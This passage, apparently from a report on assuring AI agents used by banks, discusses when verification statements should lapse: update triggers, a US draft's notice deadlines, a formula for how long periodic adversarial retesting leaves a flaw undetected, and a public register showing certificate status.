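| Evidence emerges that a transcript was false | The verifier reviews the statement and withdraws it if the error is material |

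The bank can usually notice the first three triggers because they are its own changes. If it rents the model from a supplier, the contract should require notice of updates, since the supplier might otherwise change the model without the bank knowing. The fourth trigger is harder to manage because news of new attacks comes from outside the bank. The scheme's owner is better placed than a single bank to follow these attacks and warn everyone whose certificate might be affected.

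Under the US draft, a verifier would have seven days to tell the Center if new information (including outside news), new capabilities or material changes meant that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. The developer would then have seven days to respond, with the verifier's signed opinion on whether the response was adequate. Within 21 days of the verifier's report, the developer would also have to tell the verifier what it had done. These deadlines are short for a difficult problem, but a capable thief could use a published attack in much less than 21 days. The reports would go to the government, so a bank using the model might not be told.

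Regular retesting doesn't depend on anyone recognising that a change matters. A retest with new attacks can catch a flaw from a careless edit as well as one that became exploitable because thieves learned something. How quickly it does so depends on the testers. If they return every T weeks and have an independent chance p of finding a particular flaw each time, a flaw that appears at a random moment will last on average:

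T × (1/p − 1/2) weeks

With tests every 13 weeks, as AIUC-1 requires, a team certain to find the flaw would take 6.5 weeks on average, and a team with a 50% chance would take 19.5 weeks. Using a better team can shorten the delay more than testing more often. If the weaker team tested every six weeks instead, the average would still be nine weeks, and the bank would pay for more than twice as many tests.

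The three approaches fail in different circumstances, so combining them makes sense. Triggers can prompt a quick response to a new model or tool, retests can find what the triggers missed, and a fixed term ensures that the statement expires if the bank does neither. A three-month term seems easier to defend than a one-year term for an agent that moves money and changes every week. A statement about a chatbot that only gives branch opening hours could reasonably last longer.

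Readers also need a way to learn that a certificate has ended. The bank has little reason to remove a badge promptly, and an insurer may keep a copy of a withdrawn statement in its files for years. A public register, linked from the badge, could show the version covered, the date of the last test, and whether the certificate is current, suspended or withdrawn. If the scheme withdrew a certificate because the evidence was false, the register should give that reason, since a reader who saw only "expired" might assume the bank had chosen not to renew it.
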